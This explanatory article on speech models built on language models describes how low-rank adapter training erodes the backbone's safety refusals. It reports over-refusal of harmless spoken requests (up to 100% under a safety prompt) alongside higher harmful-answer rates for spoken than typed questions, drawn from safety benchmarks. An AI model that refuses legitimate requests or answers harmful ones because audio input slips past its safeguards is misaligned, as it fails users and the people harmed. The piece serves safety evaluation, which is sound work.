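# How Low-Rank Adapters Weaken Refusals in Speech Models Built on Language Models

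## Background: speech models, refusals and low-rank adapters

A speech model built on a language model takes a recording and a typed instruction and writes a text answer. Its builders usually start with another developer's finished text model. They attach a network that turns sound into vectors, then train the combined system on speech tasks such as transcription, translation and answering questions about recordings. As part of this training, many teams train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to the language model. The original text model normally refuses harmful requests, but after speech training it may refuse fewer of them, even if the training data contained nothing harmful.

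The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this design a speech-aware text language model and distinguishes it from models that learn to continue raw speech and from models that generate speech and text together.

### From a spoken question to a written answer

Suppose someone records the question "Which train goes to Leeds?" and types the instruction "Answer the question in the recording." The recording enters the model as a waveform, a list of sound-pressure samples. The speech encoder, often taken from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, each representing a short stretch of sound.

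The language model that writes the answer, here called the language backbone, cannot use the encoder's vectors directly. Its developers built it separately, so it takes inputs in its own vector space, and a sentence takes up far fewer text tokens (words or pieces of words) than encoder vectors. A connector converts the encoder's vectors to the backbone's space and shortens the sequence if needed. If the sequence is already short, a single linear layer is enough. Otherwise, a common choice is a Q-Former, a small network with a fixed number of trained query vectors. Each query gathers a weighted mixture of the encoder's output, so the number of queries sets the number of output vectors. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard example, a model of the same name whose encoders emit 50 vectors a second and whose connector turns 30 seconds of audio into 88 vectors.

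The backbone then reads the connector's vectors and the vectors for the typed instruction as one sequence. It predicts a text token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. This is how it would handle a typed prompt, except that the connector's vectors need not match any word in its vocabulary.

A simpler alternative is to run a speech recogniser first and give the transcript to an unmodified text model. Arora and colleagues regard this cascade as a strong baseline, but it discards tone of voice, passes recognition errors to the text model and adds delay. Its advantage here is that the text model keeps the weights it had after safety training.

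### Where the refusals come from

A refusal is an answer that declines a harmful request. Language models learn to refuse after their initial training on large amounts of text and before release. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe the two established methods in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) adds direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

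A text backbone learns to refuse before it is trained on any audio. The speech team inherits those refusals, and ordinary speech data does not reinforce them. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) likewise say that audio models' refusals came from text safety training and that no audio safety data reinforced them.

Not every unhelpful answer is a refusal. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-2-chat-7B, after adapter training on harmless instructions, was asked how to make a bomb and produced database code for sending unwanted messages. The model no longer refused, but it didn't explain how to make a bomb either. Similarly, a speech model that transcribes a harmful request instead of answering it neither refuses nor gives a harmful answer. In both cases, the number of refusals would fall, but the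 number of harmful answers might not rise.

### The low-rank adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the adapter as a cheap way to retrain large models. It changes the calculation at a single weight matrix to

*y* = *Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*

Here *x* is the input vector, *y* is the output vector, and *W* is the backbone's frozen *d* × *k* weight matrix. Training changes only *A*, an *r* × *k* matrix, and *B*, a *d* × *r* matrix. *A* compresses the input to *r* numbers, and *B* expands them to *d* outputs. The builder chooses the constant α, which helps set how strongly the result contributes to *y*.

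Hu and colleagues fill *A* with random values and *B* with zeros, so the product *BA* starts at zero and the adapted backbone initially matches the original exactly. If the adapted backbone no longer refuses a typed request that the original refused, that change must have happened during training.

The rank *r* caps how many independent directions the update can have, because every change to the layer's output is a combination of the *r* columns of *B*. It also sets the adapter's size. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues reasoned that adapting a trained model to a new task requires only a low-rank change, and found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. A low-rank change can still be large, because the rank doesn't limit the size of the entries in *A*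 and *B*.

The scaling factor is the multiplier α/*r*. Doubling the rank without changing α halves the multiplier, so a comparison of ranks may also be a comparison of scaling factors. Hu and colleagues observe that with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusting α has roughly the same effect as adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training step). The meaning of "scaling factor" varies between papers. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term for α itself, which they set to 64 with a rank of 32. Under the definition used here, their scaling factor is 2.

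Placement is the choice of which layers and matrices carry adapters. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and kept the feed-forward ones frozen, partly for simplicity, although the equation also allows adapters on feed-forward matrices.

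Full fine-tuning trains all the backbone's weights directly, without an adapter, so the change to a matrix can have any rank. Adapters on every matrix, at full rank, can express roughly what full fine-tuning can. Hu and colleagues used adapters to cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

A builder can also leave the backbone frozen and train only the connector. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes this as common practice, with the speech encoder frozen too. The backbone then processes typed requests with the same weights that safety training produced, so the model refuses harmful ones as often as before. Refusal is less certain for spoken requests, because the backbone has to recognise the harmful request from the vectors that the connector supplies.

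Adapters are also partly reversible. After training, a builder can add (α/*r*)*BA* to *W* so that the model runs no slower than the original, and can later subtract it to recover *W* if someone has kept the adapter. Removing the adapter may reduce speech performance if the connector learned to work with it.

### Refusal drift

Refusal drift is an unintended drop in how often a backbone refuses harmful requests, caused by later training. Concern about it began with text models. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The increases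 were somewhat smaller after training on Dolly.

One of their tests used a model built in a similar way to a speech model. They joined Llama to an image encoder and trained it on harmless instructions about pictures, and the rate rose from 0% to 18.8%. The Llama runs used full fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about adapters.

Later work has confirmed the effect for adapters but suggests that its size can vary a lot. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained adapters on the same two collections with two small text models, and the models fulfilled more unsafe requests in every case. To test whether the training procedure itself caused this, they also had one model answer the training questions and then trained it on its own answers. The increase was far smaller, so new content or a new format seems to matter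 more than the adapter itself. This is a concern for speech models, because a typical training answer is a bare transcript and looks little like the chat replies on which the backbone learned to refuse.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dispute that the loss is inevitable. By changing settings such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step), they reduced the rate of unsafe answers after training on Dolly from 16% to about 5%, with similar usefulness. Training on a third harmless collection, ORCA, caused almost no loss. They counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, so their figures track refusals more closely than harm.

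Guo and colleagues report much heavier losses in newer models. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful-answer rate (the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful) from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama's rate still stayed above 52% when they picked the examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety. With an adapter, Llama's rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

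The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Guo and colleagues trained with a learning rate and batch size close to the harsher settings that Kim and colleagues warn against. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 69% to 55% in the same run, so some of the collapse in refusals may reflect general damage from harsh training. Harmless fine-tuning can still remove refusals from current text models, sometimes very quickly, though the loss depends heavily on the data and the settings. Roh and colleagues found the same effect in audio, with harmful-answer rates as high as 87% after harmless fine-tuning.

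Developers who add speech to a text model have to preserve its refusals and verify that they remain. To verify this, they need to compare the original backbone's answers to typed harmful requests with the finished speech model's answers to the same requests, both typed and spoken. No published experiment appears to have varied an adapter's rank during speech training and counted refusals, so decisions about rank still depend partly on evidence from text models.

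### The refusal direction as a gauge

Researchers can tell whether a model refused by counting its answers. They also estimate from the model's internals how strongly it tended towards refusal, usually using the refusal direction. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the prompt. The refusal direction is the average of these activations over one group of prompts minus their average over a contrasting group. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure, using harmful and harmless instructions as the two groups.

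Other studies derive the direction from refused and answered prompts instead. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does this, then scores a new prompt by the angle between its activations and the direction. A smaller angle indicates a stronger tendency to refuse. The score depends on which token's activations are used, and that study used the last token of the prompt for one model and the fifth from last for another.

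Researchers can track drift by recomputing the direction during training and comparing it with the original. Checking only the final model would not show when the direction changed. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked several text models during instruction tuning and found that the direction kept turning throughout. It shifted most early on, in some cases within the first pass over the data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the direction's length as well as its angle, since a shorter direction means that the model separates the two groups of prompts less sharply. Neither measurement proves that the model relies on the direction to refuse, so the study also removes the direction from the model's activations and measures how far the refusal rate drops.

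The choice of prompts matters too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals in which the model says it lacks an ability. A speech model may well say that it cannot listen to recordings, and including such answers in the refused group would make the gauge less accurate.

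Researchers also disagree somewhat about what training on harmless data does inside the model. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the original Llama's activations, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer after they trained an adapter. They conclude that the adapter disturbs the features on which refusal depends. Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning for this analysis and found that the signal for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose higher. Both could be right, since a classifier fitted to the old activations will fail if the features have moved, even if the information survives. If Guo and colleagues' account also holds for speech models, the refusal signal in the middle layers could look normal in a model that has largely stopped refusing.

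## The SALMONN recipe and what its adapter learned

Whether speech training weakens refusals depends partly on what the adapter learns from the speech data. SALMONN is a useful case because Tang and colleagues published its recipe in detail and tested what happened when they reduced the adapter's strength. Researchers still use the 2023 model as a reference point for loss of instruction following. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) compares a newer model with SALMONN and reports a particularly large improvement in instruction following.

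### From sound to Vicuna

SALMONN has two encoders because its builders wanted it to handle music and everyday sounds as well as speech. One is the encoder from Whisper-Large-v2, and the other is BEATs, a network that learned to represent non-speech sounds by predicting masked parts of recordings. Both output vectors at the same rate, so the model can join them frame by frame.

SALMONN's Q-Former works on windows of 17 frames, with each window lasting about a third of a second, and uses a single trained query to turn each window into one vector. Longer recordings therefore produce more vectors, whereas an ordinary Q-Former's output has a fixed length. The vectors also stay in the order of the sounds, which matters for transcription.

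The backbone is Vicuna-13B, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The audio vectors come before the typed instruction in the prompt, which follows the template Vicuna's developers used. Tang and colleagues froze Vicuna and both encoders, and trained only the Q-Former and the adapter.

SALMONN's adapter modifies the query and value matrices in Vicuna's attention layers. The query matrix helps determine which other positions in the sequence each position draws on, and the value matrix determines what those positions contribute. The adapter has a rank of 8 and a scaling factor of 4.0. The released code sets α to 32 by default, which gives the same factor when divided by the rank.

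The adapter's size follows from Vicuna's dimensions. Vicuna-13B has 40 layers and a hidden size of 5,120, so each query or value matrix is 5,120 by 5,120. For one such matrix, *A* has 8 × 5,120 = 40,960 weights and *B* has the same number, which makes 81,920. With two matrices in each of 40 layers, the total is

2 × 40 × 81,920 = 6,553,600

or about 6.6 million weights. That is roughly 0.05% of Vicuna, and a fifth of the 33 million weights that Tang and colleagues trained in all.

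Almost all the rest are in the connector. The model card for *SALMONN-SQA*, a speech-quality rater built on a smaller SALMONN, lists 22.8 million weights for the Q-Former and 3.1 million for the layer that projects its output into the backbone. Vicuna-13B has a wider input, so its projection would need about 3.9 million. Together, the Q-Former, the projection and the adapter have about 33 million weights, which matches the published total.

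The adapter is small, but it acts at every position in the sequence, including the typed words, so it can change how Vicuna processes typed requests as well as audio.

### The training data

In the first stage, Tang and colleagues trained the Q-Former and the adapter together on transcription and audio captioning. The transcription data came from 960 hours of LibriSpeech (read audiobooks) and 1,000 hours of GigaSpeech, and the captioning data came from three collections of captioned sounds, mainly the 2,800-hour WavCaps. They aimed to align sound with text using tasks that need little reasoning, so the adapter first learned to produce only transcripts and captions.

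The second stage was speech instruction tuning on twelve tasks, with about 4,400 hours of audio and 2.3 million samples. Transcription had 480,000 samples, and two related tasks, writing out speech sounds and transcribing overlapping speakers, had another 344,000, so the three made up about a third of the data. The largest task, at 520,000 samples, was speaker verification, which means deciding whether two stretches of speech come from the same person.

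The data also contained about 646,000 questions and answers about speech, sounds or music. ChatGPT wrote these from existing transcripts and captions, with instructions to keep the answers about speech and general audio simple and clear. Even the most open-ended task therefore mostly trained the model to give short replies, and none of the twelve tasks required it to refuse.

All the instructions in the training data were typed, so in their model card for SALMONN, Tang and colleagues describe following spoken commands as an ability that emerged without training. A spoken harmful request is further from the training data than a typed request about a harmless recording.

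### Task over-fitting

After these two stages, SALMONN did well on the tasks it was trained on but badly on most others. When given a new task, it sometimes transcribed or captioned the recording instead. Tang and colleagues call this task over-fitting.

They measured it with spoken general-knowledge questions. They counted a response as a transcript, not an attempt to answer, if its word error rate against the question was below 30%. By this measure, the model followed the instruction only 29% of the time. On the other 71%, it mostly repeated the question. Given a recording of "Which train goes to Leeds?" and an instruction to answer it, such a model would usually write out the question.

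On the storytelling task, Tang and colleagues counted any answer under 50 words as a failure, and no answer passed. The model attempted to answer 4% of the questions that required combining speech with background sounds.

They give two reasons. First, the instructions in speech training were simpler than those in text training, and the answers were less varied. Second, some of the most common tasks have nearly fixed outputs. For example, a recording has more or less one correct transcript, though there may be many good answers to a question about it.

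They formalise the account with Bayes' rule. Let *X* be the audio, *I* the typed instruction and *Y* a possible answer. Then

*P*(*Y* | *X*, *I*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*) × *P*(*I* | *Y*, *X*) / *P*(*I* | *X*)

The left-hand side is the probability of the answer given the audio and the instruction. On the right, *P*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of that answer given the audio alone. *P*(*I* | *Y*, *X*) measures how well the instruction fits the answer. The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is most probable.

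Suppose that, without an instruction, a transcript is 10,000 times as probable as a proper answer to the spoken question. If the instruction favours the answer by 1,000 to 1, the transcript is still ten times as probable. In this account, speech training shifted *P*(*Y* | *X*) so far towards transcripts and captions that many instructions could not outweigh the skew.

Bayes' rule holds for any model, so the equation alone is no evidence for the explanation. The evidence comes from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Before the third training stage, captions had lower perplexity than stories, both without an instruction and even with an instruction to tell a story.

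Tang and colleagues also removed the adapter from the instruction-tuned model and remeasured the perplexity of correct answers. It rose from 1.1 to 5.7 for transcripts and from 5.0 to 40 for captions, but fell slightly for stories, from 2.4 to 2.2. The adapter had therefore made transcripts and captions far more probable and stories only slightly less probable. It seems to have added a strong tendency to transcribe and caption while leaving most of Vicuna's earlier behavior intact.

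### Turning the adapter down

If the bias is in the adapter, a smaller scaling factor should weaken it. Tang and colleagues reduced the factor at test time. At about 2.0, half the original value, the model suddenly began to answer spoken questions and write stories, but it did considerably worse on the tasks it was trained on.

Lu, Kuan and Lee (2025) repeated the test on the released model and published figures in *Speech-IFEval*. Their benchmark adds requirements unrelated to the sound, such as answering in capital letters, using a given word or reasoning step by step. They compared SALMONN with the original Vicuna, which received a transcript and labels for the speaker's gender and emotion instead of the audio. Vicuna followed 74.1% of the instructions.

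| α | Scaling factor | Instructions followed | Transcription word error rate | Speaker's gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (original) | 4 | 36.9% | 2.6% | 72.5% |
| 16 | 2 | 64.3% | 4.9% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 68.1% | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 65.9% | 13.4% | 0% |

Most of the recovery came from the first halving. Further cuts gained little, and transcription kept getting worse. The gender scores probably overstate how much the model lost. When Lu and colleagues added a formatting requirement to the same questions, accuracy at α = 4 was 34.5%, so part of the drop must come from how the model answered rather than what it could detect.

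In the last row, the adapter was at a thirty-second of its original strength, so Vicuna was running on nearly its original weights. It still transcribed speech with only about 13% of words wrong, so the connector alone must convert much of what was said into a form that Vicuna can use.

The scaling test by Tang and colleagues shows that the adapter is strong enough to suppress abilities that the backbone still has. Their claim that it proves the adapter contains the biased distribution is a little too strong, because scaling down shrinks everything the adapter learned, including useful changes for reading audio, so the test can't isolate one component. The balance is also delicate. Their model card suggests that users who compress the model's weights to save memory lower α from 32 to 28 to keep the untrained abilities.

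### Twelve stories

Activation tuning, the third stage, was meant to remove the bias without making transcription worse. Tang and colleagues turned down SALMONN's scaling factor and had the model write twelve stories about audio clips. They then restored the factor and trained the model on those stories for twelve steps, one story per step.

The model now tried to answer 98% of spoken questions, up from 29%. It also wrote a story every time and attempted 73% of the questions that combined speech with background sounds. Transcription error did not change on the two LibriSpeech tests, but it rose from 9.1% to 10.0% on GigaSpeech, and one captioning score fell from 47.6 to 40.3.

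So few examples could hardly have taught Vicuna to write stories or answer questions from scratch. The result fits the perplexity figures, which indicate that Vicuna still had its older abilities but gave transcripts a higher probability.

Comparison runs with other training data narrow down what made the difference:

- Long transcripts did not work. The model still wrote no stories, so longer training answers are not enough.
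- Long answers to questions did work, but the model repeated itself in 4.6% of its outputs, against 0.1% after training on stories.
- Stories with audio worked when Tang and colleagues trained only the adapter and left the Q-Former alone. Spoken-question following reached 96%.
- Stories with typed prompts and no audio had almost no effect. Spoken-question following reached only 32%, and story writing 3%.

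Tang and colleagues use the same equation to explain the last result. The bias concerns the probability of an answer given audio, but typed training changes that probability given text. The test was small, and longer typed training might carry over better. Still, although the same adapter weights handled both kinds of input, typed training barely produced a change that audio training made quickly.

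Activation tuning got SALMONN to attempt the task again but did not fully restore the original behaviour of its backbone, Vicuna. SALMONN's accuracy on the spoken questions rose from 19% to 41%, while Vicuna answered 77% correctly from Whisper's transcripts. Tang and colleagues suspect that the adapter caused some loss of general knowledge.

### Other recipes

*Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes LTU-AS, a model built at about the same time as SALMONN that complicates the narrow-data explanation. Its adapter also has rank 8 and is applied to the query and key matrices of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA with Vicuna's instruction tuning. The formula used above for SALMONN gives 4.2 million weights for this adapter, matching the published count. About 6.7 million of LTU-AS's 9.6 million training samples were open-ended questions and answers, many of them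 long and varied.

Gong and colleagues report that LTU-AS followed instructions more than 95% of the time on open-ended questions about audio. On the benchmark from Lu and colleagues, however, it followed only 29.2% of instructions, against 64.7% for the matching Vicuna, a slightly larger relative loss than SALMONN's. Varied answers in the training data seem to protect instruction following on the kinds of request that the data cover, but perhaps not on many others.

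A model can become limited to transcription even without an adapter. In the first stage of speech training described in Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the company trained the encoder and connector on about two million hours of transcribed speech and kept the backbone frozen. After this stage, the model could only transcribe. Microsoft then trained a rank-320 adapter and the connector on about 100 million varied speech and audio samples, and the model learned to follow other instructions.

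Two more recipes show how much current practice varies. In *Granite-speech*, Saon, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-64 adapter for 660,000 steps on only transcription and translation, but their model switches the adapter off whenever a prompt contains no audio. In *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track*, Zanon Boito, Yadav and colleagues (2026) first trained an adapter on text-based translation and question answering. They separately trained the connector to match the backbone's text vectors, then trained the adapter and connector together on a mixture of speech and text.

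| Model | Backbone | Rank and scaling | Adapted matrices | Adapter's first training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN (2023) | Vicuna-13B | 8, α = 32, factor 4 | Query and value | Transcripts and captions |
| LTU-AS (2023) | LLaMA-7B with Vicuna tuning | 8, α = 16, factor 2 | Query and key | Audio and speech classification |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (2025) | Phi-4-Mini (3.8B) | 320 | All attention and feed-forward | Mixed speech and audio instructions |
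| Granite-speech (2025) | Granite 3.3 (2B or 8B) | 64 | Query and value | Transcripts and translations |
| NAVER LABS Europe (2026) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8, α = 16, factor 2 | All attention and feed-forward | Typed translation and questions |

Phi-4-Multimodal's speech adapter has 460 million weights, about 70 times as many as SALMONN's. These models differ in backbone, data and training length as well as rank, so the table can't show which of these best preserves a backbone's behaviour.

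A builder should also check whether a "frozen" backbone was trained on audio before it was frozen. In Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the backbone is frozen during supervised fine-tuning and only an adapter changes it. But Alibaba had already trained that backbone directly on about 20 million hours of audio data and then on another million, so removing the adapter would not restore the original text model.

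### What this implies for refusals

Tang and colleagues did not measure refusals, although other researchers have since asked SALMONN harmful questions. The link from task over-fitting to refusal drift is therefore an inference.

A refusal, like a story, doesn't repeat the words in the recording, and the speech data contained no examples of refusals. If training makes transcripts far more probable than anything else, refusals and stories should both become less likely. Before activation tuning, SALMONN would probably have transcribed most spoken harmful questions, as it did harmless ones, so it could have refused less often without giving more harmful answers.

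The account explains much less about what happens when the model does answer. Refusals and harmful answers are both unlike transcripts, so a bias towards transcripts makes both less likely but doesn't explain why the model would give one rather than the other. Something else would have to favour the harmful answer. One possible reason is that every sample in the speech data trained the model to do what the instruction asked. The twelve stories did the same, so activation tuning might bring back harmful answers more readily than refusals. Nobody appears to have tested this.

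Vicuna may still be able to refuse with the adapter on. Stories were almost as probable with the adapter as without it, and the same may be true of refusals. That would fit the refusal signal that Guo and colleagues still found in fine-tuned text models. A direct test would be to measure the perplexity of Vicuna's own refusals of transcribed harmful questions, with the adapter on and then off.

The failure of the typed stories also suggests that one adapter can behave differently on typed and spoken versions of the same request. This matters for testing, because a model that still refuses a typed harmful question may transcribe or answer it when someone says it aloud.

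## Measuring how many refusals an adapter has cost

A single test of the finished speech model can't show what its adapter changed. An evaluator needs to ask the same harmful questions of:

1. the untouched backbone, in text;
2. the adapted model, in text;
3. the adapted model, in speech.

Refusal drift is the drop in refusals from the backbone's text run to the adapted model's text run. Any further drop in the speech run is the added effect of the audio input. For example, if the backbone refuses 95 of 100 typed questions, and the adapted model refuses 80 of them typed and 60 spoken, the drift is 15 points and the audio input adds another 20.

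Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, made this comparison with 350 harmful questions, which they turned into speech with Google's text-to-speech system. They asked each question five times and had Llama Guard 3, a classifier that flags unsafe text, label the answers. Their typed prompts presented the question as the content of a recording, so the wording was close to that of the spoken test. They used Qwen-7B-Chat as the backbone for both of these models:

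| Speech model | Backbone, text | Speech model, text | Speech model, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.1% | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.1% | 10.9% | 28.1% |

The figures are the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. In both models, most of the rise came from the change to speech, so a text-only test would have missed that part. The study compared released models, so it can't isolate the effect of an adapter. It also counted harmful answers rather than refusals.

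The typed instruction accompanying the recording also affects the rate. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 28.1% for Qwen2-Audio when the instruction asked for detailed steps, and 10.1% when they supplied the recording alone. An evaluator should keep the instruction the same in every run.

Most audio safety benchmarks do not test the backbone. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models on 246 harmful questions, in both text and speech. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the typed questions and 21.5% of the spoken ones. The gap varied widely between models. The rate rose from 9.6% to 58.9% for LLaMA-Omni, but only from 6.9% to 7.3% for Qwen2-Audio. These results measure the effect of audio input, not how many refusals the backbones had already lost.

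Even the text run can be hard to set up, because some speech models require a recording. Peng and colleagues gave six models a second of silence with each typed question, but the silence itself may affect the answers. Yang and colleagues found that adding silence or noise to typed questions changed the share that Qwen-Audio answered harmfully by up to 33 percentage points, although silence had little effect on SALMONN. If a model accepts typed questions both with and without silence, both are worth testing.

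### Switching the adapter off

Unlike a fully fine-tuned model, a model with an adapter can be tested with its fine-tuning switched off. The evaluator sets the adapter's scaling factor to zero, so that each adapted layer computes *Wx* again, and repeats the typed questions. If the model always picks the most probable token, its answers should match the backbone's word for word, apart from occasional differences due to rounding.

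If the answers match, the adapter caused the drift. If they don't, something else has changed. The builders may have trained some backbone weights directly, changed the prompt template, compressed the weights or started from a different version of the backbone. After full fine-tuning, an evaluator can reload the original model, but that repeats the backbone run instead of testing the finished system.

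The check requires a copy of the adapter that is separate from the backbone, but some teams, including Roh and colleagues, merge the two after training. Roh and colleagues also started from models that already handled audio, so removing their adapters would restore those audio models, not the original text backbones. Granite-speech already answers typed questions without its adapter, so only the spoken test can measure the adapter's effect.

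It also helps to ask the spoken questions with the adapter off. If refusals return, the adapter was suppressing them. If they don't, the audio input may be the main problem, or the connector may need the adapter to convey the question. Asking the model to transcribe the same recordings would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Refusals, harmful answers and other replies

Many studies count harmful answers and treat everything else as safe, even off-topic replies. SALMONN-7B, for example, gave fewer harmful answers than its backbone, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to its many irrelevant replies. An evaluator should therefore separately count refusals, harmful answers, safe and relevant answers, and off-topic or garbled replies.

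*MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing multimodal models, has separate labels for direct refusals, indirect refusals, non-responses, partial compliance and full compliance. For one multi-turn attack, it reports 27.5% indirect refusals and no direct ones. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" could have missed all of these refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that generate both images and text, and reports that most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals.

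Studies also define refusal differently. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) counts as refusals answers that warn the user and offer a safer alternative, provided they withhold harmful help. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) counts statements of inability as refusals, but anyone measuring drift should label them separately.

A model can stop refusing entirely without any change in its rate of harmful answers. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 4 or 5 as harmful. A score of 1 means the model declined or steered the conversation elsewhere, and a 3 means it engaged with the request without giving clearly prohibited content. If training moved every answer from 1 to 3, the model would no longer refuse, but its harmful-answer rate would still be zero.

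Judging refusals directly seems no harder than judging harm. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the majority vote of five language models with human labels on 500 answers. The vote matched the human labels for 92.8% of refusal judgements and 89.6% of harm judgements.

Pan and colleagues also check whether the model understood each input by asking it a harmless question about what it perceives. They then calculate refusal and harm rates only for the inputs it understood. Among these, MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused 66.5% of harmful requests in text but 38.7% when synthetic speech accompanied the text, so misheard speech is unlikely to explain the drop. But a model may understand different questions in text and in speech, so the fairest comparison uses only questions it understood both ways.

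A model's measured refusal rate can depend greatly on how refusals are counted. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) reports that Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68% of harmful spoken prompts. Roh and colleagues found that 92% of its answers were not harmful, and described all of those answers as refusals. Answers that neither refused nor gave harmful help probably account for part of the gap.

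The prompts and synthetic voices also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to judging alone. Chance is also unlikely to explain the full 24 points. Foo and Lee's figure represents 41 refusals, which implies about 60 prompts and a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, or half the gap.

### Baselines, voices and harmless requests

An adapter can remove few refusals from a backbone that rarely refused in the first place. When Yang and colleagues asked each of a set of plain typed questions five times, Vicuna-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 68% of the questions and Vicuna-13B to 49%. SALMONN is built on Vicuna, so it is a poor choice for measuring this loss of refusals.

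Before interpreting a model's refusals, Foo and Lee required it to refuse at least 70% of harmful prompts and answer at least 80% of harmless ones. Audio Flamingo 3 failed this standard, and they excluded LLaMA-Omni altogether because it refused almost nothing. The standard suited their study of how refusals work inside finished models. A study of drift should apply it to the backbone, because applying it to the adapted model would exclude the models that had lost the most refusals. LLaMA-Omni may be one of these, given how few harmful answers it gave to typed questions in *JALMBench*.

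The choice of voice can also change the result. Across the 12 models in *JALMBench*, average harmful-answer rates stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% whichever accent, speech system or human recording Peng and colleagues used, but individual models varied much more. With a British accent instead of the default American one, SALMONN's rate fell from 38.6% to 19.1%, while Spirit LM's rose from 27.2% to 39.8%. A test with one synthetic voice may be adequate for estimating an average over many models, but it is weak evidence about a single model.

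Evaluators also need to compare refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones. An adapted model might refuse as many harmful requests as its backbone but now also refuse many harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests would show no drift, even though the model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*AOR-Bench* tests for this in speech. Yang, Chun and colleagues combined harmful-sounding speech with background sounds that make the request innocent, such as those of an emergency response. They used 50 background scenes with ten utterances each, and played the same utterances without the background as the harmful comparison. Human annotators checked a tenth of the clips and judged 92% of the utterances harmful on their own and 95% harmless with the background.

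The 12 models refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini-2.5) of the harmless clips. Going by their published scores, those two models both refused about 83% of the harmful clips, so they would have looked equally safe on a test with only harmful speech. When Yang, Chun and colleagues added a system prompt that stressed safety, refusals of harmless clips rose to as much as 100%. A repair that restores a model's refusals could therefore just be making it refuse more of everything.

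The benchmark depends on background sound, so it suits only the speech run. For the text runs, an evaluator could use typed questions that seem harmful but aren't, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

### Sampling error and training seeds

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 24 of 520 prompts before adapter training, or 4.6%. After training, the number might be 28 (5.4%) or 170 (32.7%). Another set of 520 prompts would give somewhat different numbers, and the standard error estimates how different. For a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, it is

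SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for the original rate, 1.0 for 5.4% and 2.1 for 32.7%. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The true change lies within about two of these standard errors of the measured change in 95% of cases.

| Harmful answers after training | Rise, in points | Standard error of the rise | Approximate 95% interval |
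|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 520 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −1.9 to 3.4 |
| 170 of 520 | 28.1 | 2.3 | 23.7 to 32.5 |

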